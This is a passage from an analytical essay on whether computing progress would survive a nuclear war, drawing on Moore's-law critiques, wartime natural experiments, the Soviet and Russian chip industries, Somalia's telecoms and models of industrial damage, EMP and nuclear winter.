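Tuomi also shows how the choice of dates can make an irregular trend look steady. A chip usually stays on sale for about a decade, and its price changes greatly in that time. One could date the 16-kilobit memory chip to 1976, when it became available, or to 1983, based on the number shipped. If chips double in complexity every two years, that seven-year gap makes an 11-fold difference. People who chart Moore's law usually don't explain how they chose the dates.

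He thinks the growth reflected unusual economic conditions, above all an imbalance between supply and demand that let chip makers advance the technology without much regard to what users needed. Moore's account of the 1960s only partly fits this. Moore recalled that between 1965 and 1968 the industry struggled to design complex chips that could be used in large numbers, and that it overcame this only because calculators and memory chips created new mass markets. A war that destroyed such markets could therefore slow chip development even if the factories survived.

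Kurzweil can accept much of this criticism, because he measures calculations per dollar rather than transistor counts. He argues that better circuits, processor designs and algorithms multiply one another's effects. He treats the chip as only the latest in a series of technologies, each of which took over as the previous one reached its limits. Nordhaus's results support him on this point. Computing costs were already falling fast before Moore published his forecast in 1965, and between 1982 and 2001 computing power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law implied.

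Prices fit Kurzweil's account less well. The studies that Tuomi reviews, most of them from before 1991, typically found that quality-adjusted computer prices fell by 20% to 30% a year. At that rate, prices halve every two to three years, rather than every one or two as Kurzweil claimed. Nordhaus also finds faster declines than these studies do. He explains that economists often estimate quality from a machine's components, while he measures how quickly it performs a task. Buyers also pay for much besides computation. In late 2005, a Dell computer cost $809, including $218 for the processor.

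Tuomi seems right that the trend is much less regular than its popular versions suggest. But even a price that halves every three years falls about tenfold in a decade, so his criticism doesn't refute the rapid growth since 1945. It also doesn't show what would happen in a war, because a trend's regularity doesn't determine how robust it is.

### A trend that nobody has tested

The chip industry went through a severe slump of its own in the mid-1980s, when demand was about a third of what customers had told manufacturers to expect and prices collapsed. Moore, whom Tuomi quotes, recalled that Intel cut a third of its workforce and closed about a dozen factories. Intel also stopped making its main type of memory chip, because the next generation would have required $400 million of new facilities. Yet 1985 to 1995 is the decade of fastest progress in Nordhaus's series. This is fairly good evidence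 for Jurvetson's claim about recessions, at least when rival firms remain in business and customers soon return.

The computing trend is much weaker evidence about war, because it took place during a long peace and with generous subsidies, as Gwern Branwen's *Slowing Moore's Law* describes. The essay adds that the American government paid for chip research because it saw computing as an advantage over the Soviet Union, and that nobody seriously tried to slow the industry down. Branwen would count it as evidence of robustness if Moore's law had survived a real threat, such as a nuclear war or a determined legal attack like those on file-sharing networks.

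One would expect computing progress to continue through decades of peace and subsidy even if it were fragile, because nothing happened that could break it. Sixty years of growth in such conditions is therefore weak evidence that it is robust. Nordhaus makes the related point that growth since the 1970s took place largely "in the world's most stable country".

Branwen's objection applies to the age of the chip, but the longer record includes an industrial world war. Computing as a whole came through that war growing faster than before, which shows that a very large war need not stop computing worldwide. But the American mainland escaped almost all of the fighting, and engineers there finished the war with working factories and a good supply of parts. One of those parts was the 6J6, a vacuum tube that manufacturers made in huge numbers for military equipment. The engineers who built an influential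 early computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton chose it because it was cheap and unusually reliable. One of them, Willis Ware, later said he didn't know what tube they would have used without it.

A nuclear war between the main chip-making countries could destroy the places that could play the role the United States played in computing in 1945. The survivors would also need chip factories, which are much harder to replace than a supply of radio tubes. The series covers no such situation, so extrapolating its trend can't show that computing would survive such a war.

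A worldwide series also doesn't show how the Second World War affected computing in the places that were bombed. The chart leaves out machines destroyed in air raids and machines never built because the engineers died. The machines it does include were often built in countries the bombers never reached.

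## Natural experiments on bombed cities and broken scientific communities

Air raids in December 1943 destroyed the Z3, a computer that the German engineer Konrad Zuse had finished in Berlin in 1941. It was probably the first working digital computer that could follow a program, and Zuse built it from more than 2,000 telephone relays. Air raids also destroyed an earlier machine, the Z1, along with its construction drawings.

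Zuse survived and saved his next machine, the Z4, by taking it out of Berlin near the end of the war and hiding it in a village in the Bavarian Alps. The Swiss university ETH Zurich rented it in 1950 and used it for about five years. Zuse also founded a company that made about 250 computers and built a working copy of the Z3 in the early 1960s.

The Z3 could be replaced because its designer was still alive, but by then the most advanced work had moved to the United States and Britain. ENIAC, which American engineers finished in late 1945, could do about 5,000 additions a second, while the Z3 did about one. Bombing explains little of that gap. The US Army paid for ENIAC, which used about 18,000 vacuum tubes, whereas German officials turned down a wartime proposal by Zuse's friend Helmut Schreyer for a computer with about 2,000. Germany had also lost people such as John von Neumann, who taught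 in Berlin before the Nazis took power and later led the computer project in Princeton.

Germany lost machines and people in the same few years, so Zuse's story can't show which loss mattered more. Researchers can sometimes separate the two effects by using a natural experiment, which means comparing people or places hit by a historical event with similar ones that were not.

### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

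In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared science departments at German and Austrian universities. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists, so some departments lost many of their staff while others lost none. Allied bombing later destroyed the buildings of some departments but not others. Bomber crews didn't choose targets based on the quality of the science departments, so the damage was largely a matter of luck.

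Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction persisted in the long run. (A standard deviation measures how widely output normally varies.) Losing 10% of its physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and only temporarily. The loss of star scientists did by far the most harm, which Waldinger attributes to their role in attracting other successful scientists. A department that lost its stars would keep recruiting weaker staff even after its buildings were replaced.

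The timing of the two losses may exaggerate the contrast. Reconstruction and an economic boom followed the bombing, while the dismissals came before years of dictatorship and war. But these later events don't easily explain a fourfold difference in the immediate effect.

A bigger problem for judging the effect on worldwide progress is that many of the dismissed scientists continued their work in Britain or the United States, so those countries gained part of what Germany lost. The same happened later when scientists left the former Soviet Union. If a nuclear war killed a country's chip engineers, no other country would gain them.

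### Scientists cut off from foreign research

A scientific community can also break up without anyone dying or moving. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied this using the First World War, which divided most of the world's scientists between the Allies and the German-led Central Powers. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies, excluding them from many international conferences until 1926.

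Harvard's librarians stamped each journal issue when it arrived, so the stamps show how slowly research passed between the two sides in the First World War. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach the library before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and still 100 days in the early 1920s. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

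The share of scientists' citations going to the other camp's recent work soon fell by about 85% relative to research from home. Citations to the enemy's prewar papers showed no such fall, which suggests that hostility wasn't the cause. Iaria and colleagues therefore conclude that most scientists didn't know about the new work.

To measure the effect on output, they used data on 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930 and compared fields that had depended on the other camp's best research with fields that had depended on research from home. American biochemists, for example, had relied heavily on Germany. Before the war, 32% of their citations to leading research went to work from the enemy camp, compared with 6% for American biologists. The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists' yearly output of papers fell by about a third relative to the biologists'. For physicists in Italy,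 one of the most dependent groups, the implied fall was 55% relative to a field that had relied entirely on leading research from home.

Losing access to the top 1% of research did about twice as much harm as losing access to the top 3%. In absolute terms, the more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the less productive half. The loss also harmed technology, since scientists who had depended on the other camp's research introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in American patents. For example, "magnetron", a scientific term that came into use in this period, eventually appeared in American patents 9,638 times.

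The affected scientists' relative output had not recovered by 1930, four years after the boycott ended. The data stop there, so it may have recovered later.

The authors checked several of the many other ways war can reduce research. The result holds when they account for deaths and for fighting on a country's own territory, and when they leave out chemists, the group most involved in making weapons. In more than 6,500 obituaries, they found no sign that the scientists who relied on foreign research died in unusual numbers.

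The study is less clear about how much the enmity itself mattered. The fall was about half as large for scientists who had relied on friendly foreign countries, but the main estimates don't clearly separate the two groups. Ordinary wartime obstacles to travel and post may therefore account for some of the harm.

After a nuclear war, engineers in surviving countries might be in a similar position, with working laboratories but little contact with one another. They would have digital copies of far more existing research than anyone had in 1914, but they would lack new results from elsewhere and visits from people who could show them how to reproduce those results.

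### Bombed cities in Japan

Cities have recovered better than scientific communities. American bombing in the Second World War destroyed about 2.2 million buildings in 66 Japanese cities, almost half of all the buildings there. It killed 300,000 people and eliminated two-thirds of the cities' productive capacity.

Davis and Weinstein used this bombing to study city populations and later, in *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (2004), industry. The population study covered 303 cities, about 80% of which the bombing had barely touched. The two economists used deaths and destroyed buildings to isolate the part of each city's wartime population change that the bombing caused, then tested whether the worst-hit cities grew faster afterwards.

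After allowing for prewar growth, the results imply that if bombing cut a typical city's population by 20% relative to other cities, the city had regained about three-quarters of that loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965.

Most of the people these cities lost were refugees, so much of the recovery could have been families going home. The recoveries of Hiroshima and Nagasaki are harder to explain that way. The atomic bomb destroyed more than two-thirds of Hiroshima's built-up area and killed about 21% of its people at once. In Nagasaki, where hills sheltered part of the city and the bomb missed its target, it destroyed under 40% of the built-up area and killed about 8.5% of the people. Both cities still returned to their prewar growth trends, though Hiroshima took somewhat longer than other cities.

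Hiroshima's ruined centre was the main hub of the city's economy again within five years, according to *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, which uses data for individual city blocks. The site's measured natural advantages don't explain this recovery. People may have returned to the centre because they expected everyone else to.

Davis and Weinstein looked at eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities and found that a typical city regained its share of the country's manufacturing, and even the specific industries it had before the bombing. This is more relevant to chips than population recovery is, because it suggests that a destroyed industrial cluster can form again in the same place. However, no industry of the 1940s had a process as demanding as a modern fab's.

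### Bombed districts in Vietnam

In *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, Miguel and Roland (2011) asked whether a poor country could recover in the same way. They used American military records of what was then the most intense bombing campaign in history to compare heavily bombed districts with others in a sample of 584.

Simply comparing districts by how heavily they were bombed could mislead if the bombers had mostly hit districts that were already poor. Miguel and Roland therefore also used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the wartime border between North and South Vietnam. Districts near that line received more bombs because of their location, regardless of their prospects. They found no robust harm to consumption, infrastructure, literacy or population density by 2002, and no robust increase in poverty. They write that recovery can be rapid "under certain conditions"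 but caution that other settings may differ.

Neighbouring Laos is such a setting. The United States bombed it heavily during the same war, and *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) links the bombing's lasting effects to slower growth and a slower shift towards a modern economy. Laos remains one of the world's poorest countries. Vietnam's stronger government may help explain the difference, but the two countries differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

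### How far the lesson applies to chips

Together, these studies suggest that people replace buildings faster than they replace expert communities. This makes sense because any newcomer from the countryside can help restore a city's population, but replacing a leading biochemist requires someone with years of training, usually from another biochemist.

These studies don't show that computing would survive a nuclear war as long as enough engineers did. Waldinger, Iaria and colleagues, Davis and Weinstein, and Miguel and Roland all compare places or people that suffered badly with others that suffered less, so their comparisons can't detect a loss that everyone shares. If bombing had halved the population of every Japanese city, a comparison between cities would have shown no damage. Similarly, comparing fields removes from the results the general fall in output per scientist during the First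 World War and the boycott.

Comparing cities also can't measure the effect of help that reached all of them. Reconstruction money aimed at particular places accounted for less than one percentage point of growth in Japan's hardest-hit cities between 1947 and 1960, when those cities grew by 55% to 96%. That figure leaves out most food aid, income support and industrial subsidies because those programmes didn't favour particular cities, but every city might have recovered more slowly without them.

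Each recovery, or partial recovery, also took place in a world that still had a lot to offer the victims.

| Case | What escaped damage | Outside support | Government afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| German and Austrian universities | Many departments, and science in the United States | American aid to West Germany and Austria | Allied occupation, then working states |
| Scientists after 1914 | Most laboratories in the leading scientific countries | Neutral scientists, who kept citing foreign work | Stable in Britain, France and the United States, new in Germany and Austria |
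| Japanese cities | About 80% of the cities studied | American aid | American occupation working through Japanese ministries |
| Vietnamese districts | Lightly bombed districts | Soviet aid | One government in control of the whole country |

A war that hit most chip-making countries could remove all three advantages at once. Nobody can estimate from these cases how much that would slow recovery, because each had at least one of them.

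How easily a research building can be replaced also depends on what is inside it. In the 1940s a chemist or mathematician could do good research with fairly simple equipment, and a university could move some of it away from the bombing. The loss of more specialised equipment seems harder to recover from. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) describes a study of explosions, fires and floods at research institutions. The output of scientists who lost specialised equipment in these accidents fell substantially and persistently, even though their countries were at peace and suppliers were still in business.

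This seems to conflict with Waldinger's result for bombed departments, where the fall in output did not last. The most likely explanation is that laboratories now depend more on equipment that is hard to replace. A fab is an extreme case, because its engineers have tuned the whole process to particular machines. If one fab burns down, its owner can order new machines and bring in staff from other plants. But if a war has also destroyed the companies that make the machines, someone first has to rebuild those companies and train people to run them. The loss of equipment then also becomes a loss of expertise, which did lasting damage in German universities.

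## The Soviet Union as a test of state collapse

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its chip plants and engineers survived. The breakup is therefore a better test than any bombed city of how losing a state, by itself, affects computing. But Soviet computing had been falling behind for decades, so the collapse explains only part of what followed.

### From original designs to copies

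Soviet engineers at first designed their own computers. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kiev ran test programs on its first computer, the MESM, in 1950, five years after ENIAC. In 1958, a group at Moscow State University built the Setun, which did arithmetic in base three instead of base two. Lebedev's BESM-6, which went into production in the late 1960s, did about a million operations a second. IBM's fastest machine had reached roughly that speed in 1961, so the best Soviet design was six or seven years behind.

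Soviet institutes designed machines that couldn't run one another's programs, which was a bigger problem for ordinary users than speed. In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers that differed in speed and price but ran the same software. The Soviet Union had only one series whose models were even roughly alike, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. Soviet officials wanted a common family too, so they chose to copy IBM's and called it Ryad, Russian for "row".

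The date of that choice is uncertain. The official account puts it in December 1969, when the Soviet Union signed an agreement with its East European allies, and the CIA also thought the final decision was made that year. But Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalled that a senior official of the Academy of Sciences had leaked the decision about five years earlier.

Copying seemed likely to save time and money, and it would let Soviet users run existing software. According to Levin's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, the first three models were meant to run at 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 operations a second. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, from the 1970s, estimated that the project was at least three years behind schedule and that large-scale production was still several years off. *The Soviet Bloc's United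 System of Computers* (1978) judged the finished family backward by Western and Japanese standards, but still important. *RYAD*, a forum post, says that factories eventually supplied more than 15,000 machines and that they had a reputation for breaking down.

A country that copies chips also stays behind the leader. If chip density doubles every two years and each copy takes six years, the copier is always three doublings behind and fits an eighth as many components on a chip, however good its engineers are. But the copier improves as fast as the leader does, and Soviet computing kept advancing even though it was behind.

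Soviet chip production was centred in Zelenograd, a new town near Moscow where the government brought together laboratories and factories from 1962. Engineers there also copied many American chips.

The Soviet Union never built the national computer network that Viktor Glushkov, who ran the main computing institute in Kiev, proposed in the 1960s. He wanted to use it to manage the planned economy through a centre in Moscow, about 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 local terminals. The finance minister opposed him, partly because the network would have strengthened a rival agency, the Central Statistical Administration. In 1970 the Soviet leadership approved only a much smaller scheme. Ministries then built separate systems, many of which couldn't exchange data.

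By the mid-1980s the most powerful Soviet computer, the ten-processor Elbrus-2, did about 125 million operations a second. The American Cray-1 had a peak speed of about 160 million in 1976. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that the Soviet lag in the fastest computers had grown to eight or nine years.

### Why a huge research system fell behind

The Soviet state invested heavily in research. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) cites estimates that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe accounted for about a third of world research spending in the 1970s, the same share as North America. In 1988 they had 26.6% of the world's scientists and engineers, compared with 25.4% in North America. The Soviet Union still fell behind in computing, so a government's ability to mobilise people and money on an enormous scale is evidently not enough to keep up.

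The usual explanation for the Soviet lag in chips is central planning. A factory manager who had to meet an output target gained little by stopping production to introduce a better chip. *Science in the New Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how research money came from the centre in block grants. A researcher with a rival design therefore had nowhere else to apply. But the same system built nuclear weapons and put the first person in space. A rocket programme can pick the best few parts out of a bad batch and ignore the cost, while a chip industry has to make millions of parts that work. Soviet chip makers were under less pressure to do that because most of their customers couldn't refuse defective parts.

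Secrecy did harm too, though it can't be the main cause. The Soviet authorities opened letters to and from foreigners, and scientists needed permission to publish. Moscow's international telephone exchange had only 16 circuits to the United States. Yet Soviet mathematicians worked under these restrictions and were among the best in the world. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) notes that Soviet funding was thin in fields that required experiments or equipment, and that computer science remained weak into the 1980s. Unlike mathematicians, computer designers needed equipment and depended on every factory that supplied parts.

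Secrecy also made it easier to deceive the leadership. In 1988 the physicist Roald Sagdeev told Mikhail Gorbachev in a letter that the heads of the supercomputer programme had lied to him about keeping pace with the United States. According to a magazine article reposted by The Greek Courier (2025), Sagdeev warned that China would soon overtake the Soviet Union, as its state-led chip programme later did. Gorbachev never replied, and Sagdeev lost his place on a state visit to Poland.

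From 1949 the United States and its allies also restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. Soviet agents still obtained many machines, but not the manufacturers' engineers to install and repair them. The restrictions probably mattered more as chip-making tools became harder to copy, but they don't explain why Soviet institutes built incompatible computers or why one ministry blocked another's network. Weak incentives and rivalry between ministries seem to explain more of the early trouble, although nobody can say how Soviet chipmakers would have done with free access to Western tools.

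### What happened to the scientists

Money for science ran out after 1991. Average pay in Russia was about $26 a month in 1993, and some scientists in the former Soviet republics received $7 or nothing. Laboratories ran short of supplies and sometimes lost water and telephone service. Ganguli cites Russian government estimates that by 1993 the number of researchers had fallen 6.5% at the Academy of Sciences, which did most of the basic research, and 31% in industrial science and technology, which included most chip engineering.

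Dezhina and Graham (2002) describe leading scientists taking posts abroad and thousands of others leaving science. Close to 10,000 scientists and engineers had moved from Russia to the United States by 2000, according to census estimates in Ganguli (2014).

An emergency programme showed how cheaply some of the rest could have kept working. In 1993 a foundation created by the financier George Soros began giving $500 grants, about a year's salary for a scientist, to any applicant who had published at least three papers in approved journals since 1988. A physicist with only three such papers would miss out if the earliest dated from 1987. Ganguli used this rule as a natural experiment, comparing scientists on either side of the cutoff.

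*Saving Soviet Science* (2017) studies a grant programme that reached more than 28,000 scientists. The published version reports that the grants more than doubled the output of scientists near the cutoff and led scientists to stay in science. In the 2011 working paper, each grant produced about 4.8 extra papers between 1994 and 2002, while similar scientists who just missed the cutoff published 3.5 in total. A grant also raised the chance of still publishing in 1998–2002 by 40 percentage points, from 50%. Each extra paper cost the foundation about $100.

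These numbers are imprecise. Many eligible scientists never applied, so being eligible raised the chance of getting a grant by only 15 percentage points. Ganguli therefore had to scale up a small difference between the two groups to estimate the effect on a recipient. A simpler comparison, which counts everyone who was eligible, gives an increase of about 20% a year. The study also covers basic researchers, who need less equipment than a chip plant does. Still, it is good evidence that many scientists stopped working because they lacked quite small sums.

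The grants kept people in science outside Moscow but not in Moscow, where other jobs and funding were easier to find. In Moscow, they did make the scientists who continued to publish less likely to emigrate. A second grant, worth $1,000 to a top scientist's research team, raised the leader's output by about 8% and made emigration more likely. Ganguli suggests that staying productive kept scientists employable abroad.

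### Where the mathematicians went

Borjas and Doran traced 12,224 Soviet mathematicians active before the collapse. Only 1,051 emigrated, 336 to the United States, but those who left were unusually productive. Multiplying the size of each group by its average output gives the shares in the table.

| Group | Share of mathematicians | Share of papers, 1978–91 | Share of citations to those papers |
|---|---|---|---|
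| Moved to the United States | 3% | 6% | 17% |
| Moved elsewhere | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Stayed | 91% | 85% | 66% |

On these figures, the Soviet Union lost 9% of its mathematicians and a third of its most-cited work. The second figure is probably too high, because the database counts only citations made from 2000 onwards, when the emigrants had become better known in the West. Even so, the number of researchers who leave badly understates a country's loss when its best researchers can go.

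After the Soviet emigrants arrived, American mathematicians in the same fields published less than those in other fields. Borjas and Doran compared Americans who had worked in fields the Soviets favoured, such as differential equations, with Americans in fields the Soviets had mostly ignored, such as statistics. They estimate that after 1992, someone whose research matched the Soviet pattern perfectly published 0.13 fewer papers a year than someone whose research was unrelated to it. Over 17 years that is 2.2 papers, about a third of what the average American mathematician published. The emigrants' own papers roughly made up for the papers the Americans lost, and there was no clear increase in the total.

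The number of available jobs seems to explain much of this result. University posts in mathematics hardly grew in number, so a Russian who got one often displaced an American. Chip firms were expanding in the 1990s, so an immigrant engineer was less likely to displace anyone.

The West also gained access to ideas it had overlooked. The share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled, and even papers from before the collapse received more attention. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told the New York Times in 1990 that Soviet visitors had already worked on a type of problem that had stumped him for twenty years.

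### Russian chips in 2026

The break-up divided the computer industry as well as its workforce. According to Levin's account, the first three Ryad models were made in Minsk, Yerevan and Moscow, which after 1991 were in three different countries. Russian customers could now buy Western computers that were better and cheaper than the Soviet copies. The Zelenograd plants survived on a much smaller scale, and the largest of them, Mikron, later modernised with technology licensed from the European firm STMicroelectronics.

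In September 2026, Russia's most advanced plants were making chips with a 90-nanometre process, the world standard in about 2003, according to *Застряли в начале 2000-х* (2026), which relays a Chinese report. The opening of a new plant had been delayed from 2026 to the end of 2027. A project to make silicon wafers had failed, and unpaid staff were leaving a chip research institute.

Russia's ability to make chip-making machines fell further. In 2025, a centre in Zelenograd and the Belarusian firm Planar developed a lithography machine for 350-nanometre chips, a level Intel reached around 1995. In February 2026, Denis Manturov, Russia's first deputy prime minister, announced that Russia had rejoined the countries that can make equipment for electronics, according to Soha's *Nga vừa gia nhập Top quốc gia làm chủ công nghệ*, a Vietnamese report based on the Russian news agency TASS. He dated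 the start of Russia's decline to the mid-1980s, before the Soviet collapse.

Zelenograd engineers have also built a 150-nanometre machine that draws circuits with an electron beam. It needs no masks but is too slow for mass production. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал suggests in *Россия создала установку для производства крайне устаревших микросхем* that Russia wants the machine for missiles and other products that need few chips. It also cites specialists who say Russia has no school of engineers for processes below 65 nanometres and is short of the necessary special chemicals.

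Official plans remain ambitious. CNews' *В России построят три новых микроэлектронных фабрики* (2026) describes three new fabs by 2031, one of them for 14-nanometre chips. CNews' *В России готовится к запуску новое производство чипов* (2026) reports that another planned plant, in Alabuga, has been advertising for people who can set up foreign equipment, including machines from the Dutch company ASML. Earlier target dates have often slipped, so the need for foreign machines seems a better guide to Russia's present abilities than the 2031 target.

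Russian plants now make better chips than Soviet plants ever did, so Russia's chipmaking as a whole didn't regress. Regression better describes what happened to its production of lithography machines, if Manturov is right that Russia has only just rejoined the countries that make them. That would mean a gap of roughly thirty years, during which the old designs and many of the people who had used them still existed.

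The collapse explains at most part of the 23-year lag. Britain has no leading-edge fab either, though its government didn't collapse. As the cost of a fab rose, most countries gave up and bought chips from the few that could afford to continue. Russia might have done the same under a stable government. Sanctions since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 have also made foreign tools and chips much harder for it to get.

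### Using technology without a government

When Somalia's government fell in 1991, the country had no chip industry, but it had a telephone network with about 17,000 lines. *Anarchy and Invention* (Nenova and Harford, 2004) reports that private companies had expanded the network to 112,000 lines and 50,000 mobile subscribers by 2004. In 2002 Somalia had 15 telephones per 1,000 people, compared with ten in Djibouti, Ethiopia and Kenya, where average household income was nearly twice as high.

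The companies found substitutes for a government, and many of these substitutes were abroad. They partnered with foreign firms such as Sprint and Telenor, which provided mobile phones and built new landlines. At first the networks weren't linked, so a caller in the city of Hargeisa needed connections from four companies to reach every subscriber. An association based in Dubai, which the United Nations had helped to set up, brokered agreements to link the networks. People used dollars instead of the local currencies, and Somalis overseas sent home between $500 million and $1 billion a year. To supply electricity, businesses bought second-hand generators in Dubai and charged households by the light bulb.

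*Reexamining Bureaucracy in the Context of Somalia's Telecom Success* describes a literature that credits Somalia's telecom boom to the lack of bureaucracy. This is partly plausible, because competition cut prices well below the African norm. But mobile phones were spreading across Africa in those years, under governments of every kind. Sahgal's *The state-capital nexus in fragile contexts* makes the more modest claim that advanced telecommunications and banking firms emerged despite the lack of formal state structures.

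Private firms did much worse where they could not easily charge for the benefits. Roads stayed poor, and only 17% of children were enrolled in primary school, compared with 82% in West Africa. A country in that condition can import telephones for decades, but it is not training people who could make them.

### If the leading producers collapsed together

The Soviet collapse did no visible damage to world computing, and it came during the decade of fastest progress in Nordhaus's series. This is unsurprising, because the rest of the world bought few Soviet chips and Soviet engineers mostly followed American designs.

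In the simple model of chip research, if Soviet laboratories had contributed 1% of the effort that advanced the world's best chips, losing them would at first have cut growth from 35% a year to about 34.7%, a change too small to detect. If the five economies with 87% of the world's wafer capacity also do 87% of the research, losing all of them would cut growth to less than 5% a year. That assumes other countries could continue their research without machines and materials from those five, which is doubtful.

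People in the former Soviet Union and Somalia also relied on functioning economies abroad. Soros paid scientists in dollars that still bought food, American universities hired mathematicians, and a European company licensed its chip process to Mikron. Somali firms could order telephone equipment because factories abroad were still making it. If the main producers all collapsed together, a country in Somalia's position could keep its network running only until the spare parts ran out.

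The Soviet collapse was also mild. Russia's government was weak in the 1990s, but it inherited ministries, police and an army, and it kept control of most of its territory. Somalia's government disappeared completely, but Somalia had never made computers. No country with an advanced chip industry has yet collapsed as completely as Somalia did.

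## Models of what nuclear war would do to industry

A nuclear war could damage industry through blast and fire, an electromagnetic pulse, a colder climate, and the breakdown of trade and finance. Only two nuclear weapons have exploded over cities, so researchers must model most of these effects. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) concludes that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about how governments would use the weapons, how cities would burn and how societies would respond. An error at one step of the modeling carries over into every later step.

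### Blast, fire and lost suppliers

The most direct estimate of the damage to industry comes from Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger (2024), in *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War*. They used historical data and fire modelling to work out how far destruction spreads from a bomb of a given size, then applied that radius to the industrial sites on OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained world map, to calculate how much industry a war would destroy directly.

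The area a bomb's blast destroys grows more slowly than the bomb's energy. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the energy. An 800-kiloton warhead releases 53 times as much energy as a 15-kiloton bomb, roughly the size used on Hiroshima, but its blast flattens about 14 times the area. Heat from a large bomb usually reaches further than its blast, so an estimate that ignored fire would be too low.

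In their preprint, Blouin and colleagues model two wars. In the smaller one, India and Pakistan each explode 85 warheads of 15 kilotons over the other's cities, and industrial output falls by about 5% in India and 22% in Pakistan. In the larger one, Russia explodes 2,030 warheads of 100 to 800 kilotons over the United States. They assume that Russia suffers proportionally similar damage. Industrial output falls by about 58% in each country, and by at least 20% worldwide once they include the effects on trade.

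Output falls by more than the share of factories destroyed because a factory that loses a supplier may also have to stop. Suppose a product needs ten parts, each made at a single plant, and a war destroys 5% of plants at random. The chance that all ten plants survive is about 60%, so output of such products would fall by about 40% on average. If each part had two suppliers, either of which could meet all demand, output would fall by only about 2.5%. Industries with many specialised suppliers and little spare capacity would therefore lose the most output.

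To measure this amplification in real economies, Blouin and colleagues looked at seven historical disruptions. These range from major hurricanes to the Second World War, according to Jehn's *End time economics* (2026). They fitted a power law, a curve of the form

fall in output = k × (share of infrastructure lost)^b

If b is below 1, small losses do disproportionate harm. With k at 1 and b at one half, for example, losing 1% of infrastructure would cut output by 10%, losing 4% would cut it by 20%, and losing 25% would cut it by half. (These values only illustrate the shape of the curve.)

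Seven cases are too few to estimate such a curve precisely. If they typically miss the fitted line by a factor of 1.5, the 95% range for a new case would be about threefold in either direction, even for a case of similar size. With a predicted fall of 58%, the actual fall could be anywhere from 19% to a complete stop.

The cases also differ from a nuclear war. After a hurricane, repair crews and spare parts arrive from undamaged regions, so the curve may understate the loss of output when few such regions remain. In the Second World War, output also fell because of blockades, conscription and defeat, so attributing all of the loss to bombed factories would exaggerate how much their destruction reduced output. The preprint is good evidence that output would fall by much more than the share of factories destroyed, but weak evidence that the fall would be 58% rather than 35% or 80%.

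The estimated 20% fall in worldwide industrial output also depends on trade. If the United States and Russia make about a fifth of the world's industrial goods, a 58% fall in both removes about 12% of world output. The rest must come from countries that were not bombed, whose output would fall by about 10%. The 20% figure is a minimum because it leaves out financial panic, electromagnetic pulse and the spread of the war to other NATO members. An earlier version of Blouin and colleagues' preprint put the worldwide fall at 25%.

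### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere sends out gamma rays that knock electrons off air molecules below. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, producing a burst of radio energy called an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) that can damage electronics. A slower part of the pulse drives currents through long power lines and can overheat the large transformers that connect them. One explosion a few hundred kilometres up could affect much of a continent without destroying any buildings.

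The best-known direct evidence on electromagnetic pulse comes from a 1962 American nuclear test 400 kilometres above the Pacific. It put out some of the street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, but most of the power stayed on. Modern chips run at lower voltages than the electronics of 1962, which probably makes them easier to damage, although many are in devices with metal cases or surge protection.

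In 2008, a commission set up by Congress concluded that an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) attack could bring the American economy to a near-total standstill, and that people might resort to barter if recovery were slow, according to *Global Nuclear Effects* (Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams, 2025), a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. But Blouin and colleagues described the effects of EMP on industry as poorly understood and excluded them from their main estimates.

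EMP could be especially harmful to computing because it could ruin both existing computers and the factories that make new ones, so people might have few working machines left. Long cables collect much of the energy, so unplugged computers and chips in storage would be more likely to survive. The greatest harm to fabs would probably come from losing power, and a large transformer can take more than a year to arrive even in peacetime.

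### How much soot would rise?

Nuclear winter is global cooling caused by soot from burning cities. A city fire with enough fuel can become a firestorm, in which many fires merge and a strong column of hot air carries smoke upwards. Rain and settling usually clear smoke from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above almost all weather, can stay for years and block sunlight worldwide. Jehn, who also co-wrote the industrial estimate, reports in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (2026) that in climate models the cooling begins within weeks, is deepest two to three years after the war, and affects both hemispheres.

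Researchers disagree mostly about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. The amount is roughly the product of five quantities:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel burned × soot per unit of fuel × share of soot that rises high enough

If each quantity could be wrong by a factor of two, the total could be wrong by a factor of 32 in either direction. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the total would still typically be off by a factor of about five.

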